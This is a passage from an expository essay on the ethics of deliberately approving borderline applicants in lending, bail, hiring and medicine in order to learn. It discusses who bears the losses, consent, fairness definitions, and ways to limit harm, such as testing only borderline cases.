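When an exploratory loan fails, the lender loses money and the borrower may face debt collectors, a court summons and a damaged credit record. Wei suggests that the break-even repayment rate could reflect the borrower's gains and losses as well as the lender's. For example, someone who repays may come to own a home. But Wei points out that nobody can measure what is lost when an applicant is rejected, because the outcome is missing.

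In bail, the person harmed may have no connection with the decision. If a court releases someone as a test and that person commits a crime, the victim suffers, while the defendant and perhaps later defendants benefit. If the court never tests its judgment, some people who would have stayed out of trouble remain in jail with no way to prove it. The lender's calculation can't settle this, because there is no common unit for measuring one person's injury against another's imprisonment.

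A wasted interview takes only some of an employer's staff time. But the number of interviews is limited, so giving one to an unfamiliar applicant means somebody else doesn't get one. In the hiring study, Asian applicants would have received about 320 fewer of the 2,275 interviews if the exploring model had chosen instead of the recruiters. A lender with enough capital, by contrast, can make an extra loan without refusing anybody else.

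Exploration can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose doctors want to test a drug that, unknown to them, works for 40 percent of patients. One group has a treatment that works for 80 percent, and the best treatment for a second group works for 50 percent. Each test lowers a patient's chance of success by 40 percentage points in the first group but only 10 in the second, so the plan that loses the fewest successes overall is to test only on the second group, which is already worse off. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that policies which minimise the total loss from learning do this when they can.

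One proposal is to divide the loss from deliberate approvals among groups by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from economics for sharing the gains from cooperation. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead tries to minimize the largest loss any group bears. Either rule might increase the total loss, so an institution has to decide how much extra loss it will accept to divide it more evenly.

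### Consent and equal treatment

Medicine has faced the ethical problem for longer than lending has. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) explains that exploration may sacrifice one patient's well-being to benefit others, which conflicts with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available treatment. The South African lender didn't tell applicants that chance played any part in its decision, so they hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Some might have reconsidered the loan if they had known that the officer expected them to struggle to repay it.

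A lender could address much of the objection about consent by telling applicants that it would normally refuse them and asking whether they still want the loan. A court can't ask the future victims of people it releases. The objection is therefore much stronger for bail than for loans or interviews, where most of the risk outside the institution falls on someone who has at least applied.

Another objection is that a lottery treats like cases differently. Two applicants have identical files, one gets a loan, and the lender can give the other no reason except bad luck. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, use a definition of fairness that makes this objection precise. A policy treats two people unfairly if

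difference in their chances of approval > how different they are + a small tolerance

Suppose an observer puts the difference between two applicants at 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.05. Their chances of approval may then differ by up to 15 percentage points. A fixed cutoff that falls between them exceeds this limit, because it gives one applicant a 100 percent chance and the other none. A lottery that gives them chances of 55 and 45 percent stays within it. By this definition, chance can make treatment more equal, although the person who loses the draw still gets no loan. A lottery that gives every applicant below the cutoff a 10 percent chance would still exceed the limit, because the similar person just above the cutoff is certain of a loan.

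Bechavod and Roth also show that a lender could pursue accuracy and this kind of fairness together. In their method, a panel reports a pair of applicants it considers unfairly treated in each round of decisions, if there is one. Over time, the method's average rates of mistakes and of unfair decisions become at least nearly as low as those of the best policy the panel would have accepted, even though the lender learns outcomes only for the applicants it approves.

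The exploring model in the hiring study also raises a legal problem. It used race, ethnicity and gender both to predict and to award its exploration bonus, which could count as disparate treatment under American law. When Li and colleagues removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24 to 14 percent, which was still above the recruiters' share. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly. An employer could therefore explore without using race, but with a smaller effect on diversity.

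Refusing to explore also harms people who never consented to it. Women's World Banking (2024), a non-profit that promotes women's access to finance, points out that lenders wrongly reject many creditworthy applicants, which hurts both sides. If nobody in a group gets a loan, even its reliable members can't build the record that would prove the lender wrong. The clinical trials paper warns that giving every patient the apparently best treatment may slow learning and create its own unfairness. Li and colleagues cite research in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority employment. We would expect this if employers had been wrong about the people they were rejecting and found out only when they had to hire some of them.

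### Ways to reduce the harm

The lender can cut the cost of its test by limiting it to borderline cases. If it draws all 36 people from the 60 rejected applicants with strong credit records, it should expect 9 defaults instead of 15.5, and the cost falls from 41.5 units to 9. The lender learns nothing about the 300 applicants with weak records, but it would be unlikely to approve most of them whatever it found.

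In *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, Kiefer and Larson (2004) recommend experiments of this kind. Larson worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, but the paper isn't the agency's policy. In their simulation, a bank sorts applicants into 20 grades of risk and lends only to grades 1 to 11. Its model predicts a default rate of 5.2 percent in grade 12, but the true rate is 4.1 percent. The bank can measure that rate directly by replacing its 1,000 loans in grade 11 with 1,000 in grade 12, which would add about 10 defaults among 11,000 loans. Spreading the 11,000 loans evenly over all 12 grades would add about 30. Kiefer and Larson suggest moving the cutoff a little, re-estimating the risks and then deciding whether to move it again.

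Small loans limit what the lender can lose, but they can still be large for the borrower. The median loan in the South African trial was $127, which was 40 percent of the median borrower's monthly income. Small loans can also be expensive. First Macro Bank, the Manila lender in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, charged 60 percent interest a year.

An institution can also use chance only to approve people, never to reject them. The South African lender refused nobody who would have qualified under its usual rules. A court could likewise release some borderline defendants at random but never detain anyone at random. It would lose no information about how people behave when released, since jailing someone can't reveal that. The public would still bear some risk from the extra releases. If even that risk is unacceptable, the court could randomise only whether judges see a recommendation and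 leave every release decision to them.

Learning from past policy changes puts nobody at new risk. If a lender once relaxed its cutoff for a few months, it has repayment records for people it would now reject, and it has already taken the losses. Those records are useful only if today's applicants resemble the earlier ones. If the records lost 10 percent of their value each month, they would retain about 2 percent of it after three years.
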